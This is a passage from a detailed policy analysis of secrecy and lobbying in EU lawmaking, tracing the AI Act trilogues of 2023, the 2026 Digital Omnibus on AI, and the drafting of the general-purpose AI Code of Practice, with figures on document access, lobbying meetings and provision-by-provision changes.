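Of the total, 17,557 were working papers, which the Council restricts by default. Until 2025, it listed these papers only in batches, usually twice a year, so outsiders often didn't know what to ask for. It now lists each one straight away. The 87.9% figure doesn't show when the documents became public. A paper released the day after a working party met counts the same as one released after the law passed, although only the earlier release would have let a reader influence the text.

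The European Parliament's civil liberties committee voted 72 to 1 for the Parliament's *Report on public access to documents* (2026), which calls the LIMITE marking of most preparatory documents in ongoing procedures a "disproportionate restriction" on citizens' rights. The committee also asks all the institutions to comply with the 2018 judgment against the Parliament on four-column documents.

People who want a restricted paper have to request it. In 2025, the Council received a record 3,881 requests from 1,159 applicants. It granted full access to about 74% of the documents they asked for, partial access to 12%, and refused the rest. Replies took 17 working days on average. Eight people who worked for the same public affairs consultancy filed 842 of the requests, or 21.7%. They averaged about 105 each, while the other applicants averaged fewer than three.

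Critics of secrecy can take this as evidence that access on request favours people with money. A firm can pay staff to watch the register, request each paper as it appears and pass the contents to clients. The Council doesn't have to publish the papers it releases on request, so competitors and charities may never see them. Very few charities could pay eight people to make two requests a week each.

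The same figure can also support the opposite view, because the consultancy used a legal route open to everyone and would probably not have filed 842 requests if its contacts already supplied all the papers it wanted. Kogelmann would say the figure also fits his argument against openness, since the people who make most use of a right created for citizens are professionals who represent interests. The Council doesn't name the firm, its clients or the laws it was tracking, so readers can't tell from the report whether the requests changed anything.

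If the Council published working papers when it issued them, the consultancy would lose the advantage it gets from filing requests but keep the advantage of having staff who read the papers. The Council's register had about 125,000 visitors in 2025, 26% of them in Belgium, so a large share of its readers probably already work in or around the EU institutions.

Some outsiders speak to the Council's preparatory bodies in person. The Council's ambassadors authorised 253 interest representatives to attend meetings in 2025, of whom 152 came from charities and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and 31 from companies, consultancies and business associations. *Business lobbies dominate secret channel to influence Council*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, covered 30 months of meetings of the working party on competitiveness up to 2021. In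 those meetings, by contrast, businesses supplied 52 of the 80 outside speakers, and NGOs and trade unions only four.

The two counts are compatible because the Council's covers all its preparatory bodies, while the campaigners chose one that deals with industry. The Council also adopted guidelines on outside speakers in July 2021, after the group complained. But the total of 152 NGOs is weak evidence about AI rules if most of those organisations spoke about other subjects, such as foreign aid. The Council names the guests in each body's agenda, so a researcher could count the speakers at the meetings that dealt with AI.

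### How long trilogue papers take to appear

Shortly after the 2018 judgment, Sven Giegold, then a member of the European Parliament, asked its president to publish the four-column documents for all 127 ongoing trilogues. In *Transparency of EU legislation*, Giegold counted only four trilogues for which the documents were available. De Capitani has since requested them repeatedly. He filed 27 requests between March 2023 and June 2026 on AsktheEU, a website that shows the whole correspondence.

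His 24th request covered trilogues held between 9 January and 20 February 2026. The Parliament registered it on 23 February and had 15 working days to answer. In mid-March, it extended the deadline by another 15 working days (De Capitani, 2026, *Agendas and legislative preparatory documents*). It then released papers on five laws. By then, any paper from a meeting in early January was more than two months old.

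The 27th request included the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its negotiators met on 28 April and 6 May and announced their deal on 7 May. De Capitani (2026) asked for the papers in June, and on 6 July the Parliament again extended its deadline. By then the Parliament and the Council had held their final votes, so the Parliament released the tables too late for anyone to use them to argue for a change in the law.

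De Capitani causes part of this delay by covering several weeks of meetings in each request. Someone who sent a request the morning after a trilogue could get an answer sooner. But the Parliament's committee reports that it handles access requests in about nine working days on average, so his take unusually long. Even an answer within the normal three weeks can come too late, since the last two meetings on the AI amendments were only eight days apart.

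In 2015, the Parliament argued that an unfinished fourth column would give people an inaccurate idea of the institutions' positions. In its replies, it now releases the tables with a sentence explaining that nobody should treat the fourth column as agreed, which undercuts that argument.

### Who obtains the texts anyway

The official record leaves out informal access, so researchers have to ask the people involved. The political scientists Christilla Roederer-Rynning and Justin Greenwood, who have studied trilogues through interviews, titled a 2021 article *Black Boxes and Open Secrets*. Another set of 63 anonymous interviews, held between 2015 and 2020 with members of the Parliament, officials, diplomats and advisers, supports both descriptions. Almost nothing about the talks reached the public officially, but information flowed freely among the institutions and to some outsiders with contacts.

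One reason is that the Parliament employs few technical experts. Members and their staff described lobbyists as a main source of knowledge about complicated laws. One member who had worked on the energy efficiency of buildings said she had known nothing about the subject and learned from lobbyists, both those who contacted her and those she contacted. A lobbyist who explains an issue to a negotiator is also likely to learn from the negotiator's questions which points are still open. AI testing is at least as technical as building standards, and many of the people who understand it best work for the companies the rules would bind.

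Like companies, campaigners who share a negotiator's aims can benefit from inside information. One interviewee's office kept consumer organisations informed about the state of a trilogue, and the organisations passed the information to the German press to put pressure on their government. Those left out included ordinary citizens, national parliaments and groups without contacts. One member of the European Parliament estimated that only a third to a half of members understood what they were voting on.

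Interviews like these can show that a channel exists, but not how often people use it. Interviewees also choose which stories to tell, and most are less willing to admit leaking a text to a company than to a consumer group. A fair comparison would require counting how many businesses and how many charities received the same working text, and when, but no study has done this.

### What lobbying records add

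Company lobbying on digital rules has grown since the AI Act talks of 2023. The digital industry raised its annual lobbying spending from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, puts the 2025 EU lobbying budgets of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million in total. In the first half of that year, large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once every working day on average, and AI was the most common subject.

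These sums don't measure how well the lobbying worked. The companies also lobbied heavily against the EU's 2022 laws on digital markets and online platforms. Both laws passed, although SOMO attributes several concessions to the lobbying, including the loss of a full ban on advertising that tracks users. A company may also spend more because it expects to lose.

Lobbying registers can also mislead readers about who is behind a message. During the talks on digital markets, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most didn't remember signing. SOMO reports that a lobbying firm ran the group and that Google paid for its EU work. The group replied that its website discloses the partnership with Google. Records of lobbying contacts are more useful when they show who pays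 for a message as well as who delivers it.

The most detailed recent study concerns Omnibus I, a 2026 law that weakened the EU's rules on companies' sustainability reporting and on harm in their supply chains. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, analyses published lobbying meetings and a closed roundtable that the Commission held in February 2025 in place of a public consultation. Businesses made up at least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the Commission's list. Only 13 described themselves as NGOs, and 12 weren't on the EU's lobbying register. The participants were about 0.5% of registered organisations, but accounted for more than a tenth of the lobbying meetings that the Commission had published since December 2024.

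The Commission did not publish the list of participants. Transparency International EU got it 17 months after the roundtable, about five months after the law's adoption, and only by appealing against the Commission's first response. Senior Commission officials must normally disclose meetings with lobbyists and publish minutes, but this duty doesn't apply when the Commission itself asks for information or expertise, so the published meetings understate how much contact officials had with lobbyists.

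The records clearly show unequal access, but they don't show how much it mattered. A government that wants to cut paperwork for companies has good reason to consult them, and the Commission had announced its aim before the roundtable. ExxonMobil, which met the responsible commissioner the day before the roundtable, later claimed that the supply-chain law had been "modified because of our advocacy". That claim is more direct evidence of influence than a count of meetings, but companies and their lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their success.

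### When a law matches a lobbyist's request

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, which covered data protection as well as AI, with position papers from technology companies and their associations. Some of the proposed changes closely match what the companies and associations requested. The AI Act required companies to register in a public database any system that fell into a high-risk category but that they had judged not to be high-risk. Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, asked the EU to drop this requirement, and the Commission proposed deleting it. Companies and associations also asked the EU to delay the rules on high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed a delay of up to almost a year and a half.

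Matches like these would be expected if the companies had influenced the Commission, but also if officials had reached the same view independently. An official who believed that companies couldn't comply before the technical standards were ready might have proposed a delay without reading any lobbying papers. Officials' thinking may also have shaped the requests, since lobbyists follow it and may concentrate on requests that already have a good chance of success.

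Some matches between lobbying requests and the final law are also due to chance, and a list of successes doesn't show how many. Suppose officials could plausibly make 100 changes to a law and a trade association asks for 40 of them. If the officials choose 20 changes without reading its paper, about eight will match on average. Those eight would look like strong evidence of influence if printed beside the association's requests. Sixteen matches would be hard to explain by chance, but the officials and the association might still have reached the same view independently. To distinguish influence from chance or agreement, a reader needs to know which requests failed and how often the association's opponents got what they asked for.

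The campaigners themselves think that insurers, rather than technology companies, were decisive in loosening the rules on automated decisions. They also report that the German government pushed for limits to people's right to see their own data, and that Google had lobbied that government for similar limits. Google may have persuaded German officials, who then persuaded the Commission, or the officials may already have agreed with Google. The wording of the proposals doesn't settle this, because Google proposed an exception for requests that take disproportionate effort, while the Commission proposed one for people who abuse the right.

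Copied wording is stronger evidence. For part of REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, researchers traced 61% of 1,413 amendments by members of the Parliament to lobbyists. This shows where the wording came from, but not that the lobbyists changed the law. Other members may have voted the amendments down, and a member who already agreed with a lobbyist might have acted the same way without the draft.

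A company may have influenced a law even if nothing in the text matches its requests. A lobbyist who persuades officials to drop an idea before they write it down leaves no text to compare. Comparing final texts would also miss delays. According to the campaigners, a court document revealed that Google had described itself as "successful in slowing down and delaying" an EU privacy law.

Dated drafts would help to separate these explanations. If a narrow definition appears in the fourth column the day after a company's meeting with the rapporteur, and no government or political group had asked for it, influence is the most likely explanation. The four-column documents that the Parliament releases would supply the dates, even when they come too late to change the law. Researchers would also need the requests, which may not be on public record for meetings that fall under the Commission's exception.

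## The AI Act trilogues of 2023 and 2026

Parliament and the Council negotiated the AI Act in 2023 and amended it in 2026, both times behind closed doors. Papers from both rounds that leaked or were released later, including several dated drafts, show what changed during the talks, what each side was considering on particular days, and sometimes which companies already knew.

### From Parliament's draft to the December deal

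The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while the Council was finishing its position, which left the Commission to settle most of the rules for these models later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, describes what happened next.

In March 2023, Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk, which would have subjected them to the Act's heaviest duties. The text Parliament settled on in June was milder. Its Article 28b created separate duties for providers of foundation models, who would have to show how they had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

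By October, the negotiators were discussing tiers. Independent auditors would regularly vet the top tier, "very capable foundation models", and the providers would need a strategy for reducing risks. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that this tier would cover about ten providers.

The compromise collapsed in November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. About a week later, Reuters reported on a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, which are short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral AI in Paris had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Germany's Aleph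 Alpha had raised $500 million.

The last session began on 6 December, paused after 22 hours, and ended in a deal late on 8 December. The deal put binding duties on providers of all general-purpose models, and heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk. The three governments got their codes of practice, but as a way for providers to show that they complied with these duties rather than as a substitute for them.

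### Three safety duties, before and after

| Duty | Parliament's position, June 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Providers of all foundation models test and analyse them throughout development, by methods "such as" model evaluation with independent experts | Providers of models with systemic risk evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results; outside testers are optional |
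| Incident reporting | No duty for foundation models; providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay |
| Threshold | None; the duties cover every foundation model | The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training compute; the Commission can also designate smaller models |

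The final version is narrower than Parliament's because it exempts most models from the testing duty, but it is stricter in some ways. Models above the threshold must undergo adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, a method Parliament had not named. Negotiators added the duty to report incidents with models during the closed talks, so secrecy did not simply remove safety rules from the text.

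The text lost most on independent checks of the companies' own testing. Parliament's version was softer than it looked, because it mentioned outside experts only as an example of a suitable method. The October draft went further and proposed regular outside vetting for the top tier, but that proposal was gone by December. A recital, which explains a law but creates no duties, says providers may use internal or independent external testing.

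Microsoft had asked member states to remove the references to independent experts, and the US government had suggested in August that experts "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". The text moved towards what these insiders wanted during a closed stage. But the three governments were resisting every binding duty at the time, and dropping the auditors may have been one of the concessions that won their consent. The available drafts don't show who proposed the deletion, or when.

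Other requests from the same companies can be checked against the final Act, which gives a fairer picture than a list of successes.

| What companies asked for in 2023 | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Granted |
| Put duties only on the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly granted; other models have lighter duties |
| Reject the tier for advanced models | Google | Refused |
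| Drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Mostly refused; providers must publish a summary of their training content |
| Confine transparency duties to images, audio and video | Microsoft | Refused; the duty to mark AI-generated content covers text too |
| Replace reporting on environmental impact with energy efficiency | Microsoft | Largely granted; providers document energy use |

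The table covers only the requests that *Byte by byte* quotes, so it doesn't give the companies' overall success rate. It does show that they lost some arguments they cared about and didn't all want the same thing. Microsoft asked to regulate only the top tier, while Google asked to abolish that tier.

### What the lobbying counts leave out

On the day the December session opened, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* reported that 86% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 had been with industry. Of 97 meetings, 84 were with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google, while 12 were with civil society and one was with academics or research institutes.

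Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, up to 12 October. Two-thirds were with industry, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022, and about one in ten was with civil society. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament voted in June. That is roughly 40 a month before the vote and 13 a month afterwards, so fewer meetings were on the public record once the closed talks began. Some of the lobbying had moved to the Commission, where meetings peaked in June and July, and to national governments, which Google and Microsoft were sending position papers in September.

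The counts are least informative about those governments, which is a serious gap because France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained its papers on lobbying from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests, and no register covers comparable contacts in Paris, Berlin and Rome. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and adviser to Mistral, publicly attacked the proposed rules and helped organise an open letter against them signed by 150 European companies, but nobody has published a record of what he said to his former colleagues in private.

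The Commission figures also cover only senior officials, while the specialists who draft wording work below that level. Counting meetings gives a courtesy call the same weight as a negotiation over a definition. The count also needs a baseline, because far more companies than charities have a direct stake in a law on AI products. Comparing how many requests officials turned down from charities and from companies would be a better test, but the published data doesn't include refusals.

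Corporate Europe Observatory put the digital industry's lobbying budget at €113 million in 2023, up 16% from €97 million in 2021. Consumer prices in the EU rose by about as much over those two years, so the budget barely grew in real terms. The total covers lobbying on every digital law, so it doesn't show how much the companies spent on lobbying about AI.

### Who knew about the tiers, and when

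The press first reported the tiered approach on 17 October 2023. Four days earlier, Microsoft had sent member states an "updated position" asking for rules on "only the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the company had inside knowledge of the talks.

That is probably right, because Microsoft called the paper an update and its wording resembles the top tier then under discussion, but the wording alone doesn't prove it. Google had already proposed in early September that the law should cover only the most capable models, in high-risk uses, so the idea had been circulating for weeks. An anonymous European tech expert told the campaigners that Microsoft was "just the best lobbying entity in Brussels" and that "they detect everything". The expert was describing Microsoft's reputation and didn't identify a leak.

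Meta sent governments a 134-page table that copied the layout of a trilogue document, with "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column. Anyone could have filled in the first three columns from the institutions' published positions, so the table does not prove that Meta had access to the working text. It does show how much staff time Meta could spend. A charity with two people working on AI would struggle to rewrite dozens of articles and justify each one.

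Information also reached the companies' opponents in time for them to object. During the autumn, the Commission proposed letting providers assess for themselves whether a system on the high-risk list posed a significant risk. Over a hundred civil society organisations signed a statement against this "dangerous loophole", and Parliament's legal service criticised it in an opinion. The negotiators still agreed in principle to an adjusted version in late October.

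It is harder to judge whether leaks hardened positions. The best test is the joint paper of France, Germany and Italy, which put three governments on record against binding rules in the middle of the talks. They still accepted binding duties about three weeks later, although the Council has argued in court that governments can't retreat from positions the public has seen. The publicity may have made the retreat more awkward, since France kept criticising the deal until ambassadors approved it in February 2024.

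The public first saw the full text in January 2024, when the journalist Luca Bertuzzi published the entire four-column table. Laura Caroli, who had negotiated for Benifei's office, then posted a more readable version. The leaks let companies and charities study the Act before the final votes. By then, governments could still reject the deal but had little chance of amending it.

### The 2026 talks and the dispute over products

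The most contested point of the Digital Omnibus on AI concerned products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, which already have their own EU safety laws. Annex I of the Act lists those laws in two sections. AI built into products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly. Most of the Act doesn't apply to products under Section B, and the EU instead adds AI requirements to the product laws.

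Parliament wanted to move all twelve laws from Section A to Section B, and the Council wanted to move none. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had publicly promised to free industrial AI from what he called a regulatory straitjacket. In Casovan's *AI Act Omnibus*, Parliament's co-rapporteur Michael McNamara accepts the case for reducing overlap but warns that the change could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Because Parliament had published its mandate, more than 40 civil society organisations were able to raise the same concern.

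The second trilogue, on 28 April, collapsed over this point after 12 hours. Time was very short because the high-risk rules would start to apply on 2 August unless a delay became law first. The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal the next morning after nine hours.

| Topic | Parliament's opening position | Council's opening position | Deal of 7 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | In favour | In favour; the wording differed | Ban applies from 2 December 2026 |
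| Twelve product laws in Section A | Move all | Move none | Move machinery only |
| Supervision of AI systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model | National authorities may step in if the AI Office doesn't act | AI Office alone | AI Office, except in areas such as policing, borders, courts and finance |
| Deadline for existing systems to mark AI-generated content | 2 November 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
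| Deadline for national test environments ("sandboxes") | Earlier than the Council's | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2027 |

Only the third of these topics concerned general-purpose models, and it was about who supervises a system, such as a chatbot, when its developer also made the underlying model. None of the five covered the duties to evaluate models and report incidents. The 2026 round is therefore better evidence of how EU negotiators bargain over AI than of what happens to frontier safety rules in closed negotiations.

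### The Presidency's list of fallback options

Cyprus, which held the Council's Presidency, had offered Parliament a six-part package that kept all twelve laws in Section A but reduced duplicate paperwork. Between the April and May sessions, it asked the ambassadors which of four options their governments could support if the package wasn't enough. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026), dated 30 April and marked LIMITE, sets out the question.

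| Option | What Parliament would get | In the adopted law? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The existing package, with no additions | Much of it, including the new definition of "safety component" word for word |
| B | The package, plus a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the Commission to limit overlapping duties, and quality management added to the duties it could limit | Yes |
| C | Everything in B, plus the other duties of providers, importers, distributors and users of high-risk systems | Yes |
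| D | The law on machinery moves to Section B | Yes |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the deal combined options C and D and went slightly beyond both. The Presidency had offered to let the Commission limit duties through implementing acts, which committees of national officials control. The final law instead uses delegated acts, which Parliament can veto.

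Anyone outside the Council who had read this list on 30 April would have known where the governments might end up, which is the information secrecy is supposed to protect. For example, if Parliament's negotiators valued the existing package at 5, the same package with machinery moved at 8, and a collapse at 0, holding out would make sense only when they thought the chance of getting machinery was above 5/8, or about 63%. Seeing a written question to the ambassadors about machinery would raise their estimate.

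The rest of the paper might have lowered a reader's expectation that machinery would be moved, because the Presidency also recorded "near unanimous opposition" among the governments, on 22 April, to moving any of the laws. The paper contains the question put to the ambassadors but not their answer, so a reader would have learned that the Presidency was willing to ask about machinery and that most governments had recently said no. The list would also have shown Parliament that the other eleven laws weren't on offer, which might have made it easier to settle for one.

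The Council of the European Union's earlier *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 17 April, has its own options A to D. Option B added new work on technical standards, option C narrowed the range of risks that make a product high-risk, and option D moved some laws, "for example the Machinery Regulation". By 30 April, the Council's standing offer included the contents of B and C. A week later, the Council conceded machinery as well. Parliament had refused at the second trilogue and received more each time the Council returned, a pattern that a negotiator would especially want to keep secret.

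### A leak a week before the collapse

Part of that pattern was visible at the time. On 21 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the Presidency had drawn up four graduated options for meeting Parliament on industrial AI. A copy of the 17 April paper now online carries Table.Media's watermark. Parliament's negotiators could therefore have known, a week before the second trilogue, that the Presidency had raised the possibility of moving machinery. At that trilogue they rejected a package that did not include the move.

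The sequence fits the prediction that exposing a fallback position makes the other side hold out, but several other explanations fit equally well. Parliament had voted for the transfer of all twelve laws in March, before any leak, and the largest member state publicly supported its position. The ambassadors ruled out any transfer the day after the report appeared, so the leaked option was out of date by the time of the trilogue.

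Participants gave different accounts of the night, and none of those below mentions the leak. The Presidency wrote to the ambassadors that Parliament had briefly seemed "on the verge of accepting" its "very generous" package. *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (Bracy, 2026) quotes three members of the Parliament. Arba Kokalari, the co-rapporteur from the centre-right European People's Party, said the Council had to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy. Benifei, a Social Democrat, said a complete transfer would split the Act into twelve separate regimes. Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, blamed a "German EPP coup together with the far right".

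These accounts suggest that Parliament's team was divided and that its largest group was under pressure from Berlin. Merz's coalition partners disagreed with him. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the Social Democrats in the German parliament wrote to their European colleagues the day before the trilogue, under the heading "VERY URGENT!", urging them to oppose any weakening of the Act's common approach. With so much of the political disagreement already public, a leaked list probably had little influence.

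### Who had the papers in 2026

The 30 April paper was on the Council's public website by 11 August 2026, three months after the deal, and may have appeared there earlier. The Austrian parliament's register lists a Council paper with the same title, received on 30 April for the ambassadors' meeting of 6 May. Members of a national parliament may therefore have been able to read the Council's fallback options before the trilogue, while the European Parliament, which was negotiating against the Council, had no right to see them. Many of these national members belong to the same party families as the negotiators.

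Other restricted papers also reached outsiders. In February, Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* described 226 pages of governments' comments that the news service had seen. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains the views of 21 governments. It carries a notice restricting it to "a specific community of recipients" but is now on the Council's website. A complete four-column table, the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is on the website of vbw, a Bavarian business association. It is 228 pages long and is timestamped 20:07 on 8 May, the evening after the deal.

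The timestamp shows when the institutions produced the table, not when vbw received it, so the association may have obtained it after the negotiators had settled everything. Still, a regional business group whose members build machines obtained the full table, while people without such contacts had to rely on press releases, which could mislead. For example, Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* relays the Council's statement that implementing acts would settle overlaps with product laws, but the table provides for delegated acts.

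Eleven of the 30 April paper's 20 pages reproduce compromise texts that the Presidency had already negotiated with Parliament or offered to it. The fallback options and their draft wording take up parts of four pages. The Ombudsman distinguishes between fallback positions, which may stay secret, and proposals that the other side has seen. Under that distinction, the Council could have released most of the paper on the day it was written.

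Releasing the draft early could have helped with at least one safety question. The draft ban on AI that generates child abuse material had an exception for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce forbidden content so that its developer can fix the weakness. Without it, testers might have feared breaking the law by checking whether a model complied with it. The exception was still in square brackets on 30 April. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps it, but the researchers who do this testing could have told the negotiators whether the wording worked if they had had an official text to comment on.

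### Secrecy, compromise and influence in the two rounds

Both rounds reached agreement after a breakdown, as defenders of closed talks would expect, but deadlines explain this equally well. In 2023, the negotiators wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024, and in 2026 they had to finish before August. Neither round was fully closed, and there is no comparable set of open talks, so the agreements can't show how much privacy contributed.

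In 2026, both sides gave ground on positions they had published, including the Council on machinery, where its opposition had been close to unanimous two weeks earlier. France, Germany and Italy also gave ground on published positions in 2023. The claim that governments can't abandon a position once the public knows it therefore looks too strong for AI rules. Governments may still need privacy while deciding how far to retreat. These cases don't show whether Cyprus would have put option D in writing if it had expected Parliament to read it.

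The second prediction, that secrecy favours insiders, fits 2023 better than 2026. Outside vetting was dropped between October and December 2023, in line with requests from Microsoft and the US government. In 2026, industry's largest gain, the machinery exemption, came from a demand that Parliament had made in public, and the closed talks cut that demand from twelve laws to one. By the number of laws, the compromise was much closer to the Council's position than to Parliament's, although *EU AI Omnibus deal reached*, from the British technology trade association techUK, says it landed "somewhere in the middle".

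Technology companies also lost an earlier concession when the negotiators restored the public registration duty, which Dot Europe had wanted dropped and the Commission had proposed deleting. Several lobby groups were dissatisfied, Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association called the deal a "missed opportunity", as did DigitalEurope, which had wanted medical devices exempted too.

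The clearest drawback of secrecy in 2026 was a provision that had appeared in no institution's opening position. In the 8 May table, the recital explaining the Commission's new power to limit high-risk duties is blank in the columns for the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Its text appears only in the fourth column, so it emerged during the closed talks. The Commission can use the power only if a product law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall, but the Commission itself will judge whether those conditions hold.

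The European consumer organisation BEUC objected on the day of the deal. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reports the criticism that the clause gives the Commission a back door to remove more AI systems from the Act without a new law. The Presidency had described the mechanism to the ambassadors on 17 April and drafted an article for it by 30 April. A consumer group that had seen that draft could have asked for a narrower power, or for published evidence that protection was equivalent, before the negotiators met on 6 May.

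## Drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice published three versions before the final text, so outsiders can trace how a duty changed between versions. They can do this for a trilogue only when papers leak. The companies that make the models also met the chairs separately, and from April to July 2025 the chairs finished the Code without publishing another draft. Comparing the versions shows which changes the same authors, working under the same law, made in public and which they made in private.

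### Who could reach the chairs

The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), about 1,000 stakeholders took part, including member-state representatives and observers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, researched with LobbyControl through insider interviews and confidential lobbying papers, puts the number of participating organisations at nearly 400.

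| Channel | Who had it | What it allowed | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comments | All participants and observers | Answers to a survey on each draft | The chairs' notes on their changes, in drafts two and three |
| Working group meetings | All participants | Questions sent in beforehand, ranked by other participants' votes | A summary for all participants |
| Provider workshops | Just over 30 model companies | Direct discussion with the chairs | The Commission promised minutes to all participants |
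| Meetings with governments and Parliament | National experts on the AI Board; a joint working group of two Parliament committees | Presentations by the chairs | Dates and subjects |
| Civil society workshop | Civil society groups | One meeting, after draft three | Participants' accounts |
| Private lobbying | Anyone with access to the Commission or a government | Requests made outside the drafting process | Only what campaigners or journalists obtained |

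In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". This was true by headcount, as fewer than one in ten of the participating organisations were on the reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops. But the chairs decided what to write, without a vote by participants, so time with the chairs mattered more than numbers, and the model companies had more of it.

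Other participants said they could do little in meetings. The AI Office normally took the ten submitted questions with the most votes, although sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said they could react to speakers only with emojis. But Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act didn't oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all.

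Participants also struggled to find allies, though the model companies could meet one another at their workshops. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards.

The Commission said in December 2024 that it would share the minutes of the provider workshops with all participants. The following spring, anonymous sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had distributed them. The AI Office may have sent the minutes later, but the last deadline for written comments was 30 March 2025, after which participants could no longer use them to respond to what the companies had told the chairs.

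The schedule also favoured organisations with large staffs. Participants had 27 days, including Christmas and New Year, to comment on draft two, and 19 days to comment on draft three. Draft three arrived about three weeks late and, according to participants, without warning. A charity with one or two people working on the Code would have had to drop its other work to respond in time. Even so, the chairs received 354 written submissions on draft one. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports another 336 on draft two.

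### The last stage, without a public text

The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the AI Act's 2 May deadline. The closed stage that followed the comment period had lasted 102 days, almost as long as the 117 days between the first and third drafts. The chairs had mentioned a fourth draft in one note but never published one.

Civil society had some access to the closed stage. The European Commission announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and for firms that build products on the models. Van der Geest said that civil society got a single workshop, at which the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. The final text shows that larger changes were possible. After the third draft, the chairs removed a named security standard,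 turned a commitment to protect whistleblowers into an example of good practice, and lengthened the time for which companies must keep records of incidents.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the Code. Paul Nemitz had retired as a director at the Commission that year, so he may have had good sources there. But the article is an opinion piece that names no source for this claim, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which has its own views on how strict the Code should be. If the claim is true, it is the clearest case in the drafting of insiders commenting on a text that nobody else could read.

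### Six provisions from draft to draft

The tables below follow six duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs explained most of their changes in notes under each commitment, both in Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and in draft three. Those notes also show much of what draft one contained. DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* adds a summary of draft one's list of risks. The final duties are in the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

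A "framework" is a company's written plan for managing the risks of its models, and a "model report" explains why the company thinks a particular model is safe enough to release. The security duty is meant to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. RAND, a US research institute, ranks such protection by security level. Level 3 (SL3) should stop well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, including insiders.

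| Provision | Draft one (November 2024) | Draft two (December 2024) | Draft three (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | A taxonomy by type, nature and source | Five: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Four; discrimination moves to a list for "potential consideration" | The same four, plus a duty to search for others, with discrimination among the examples |
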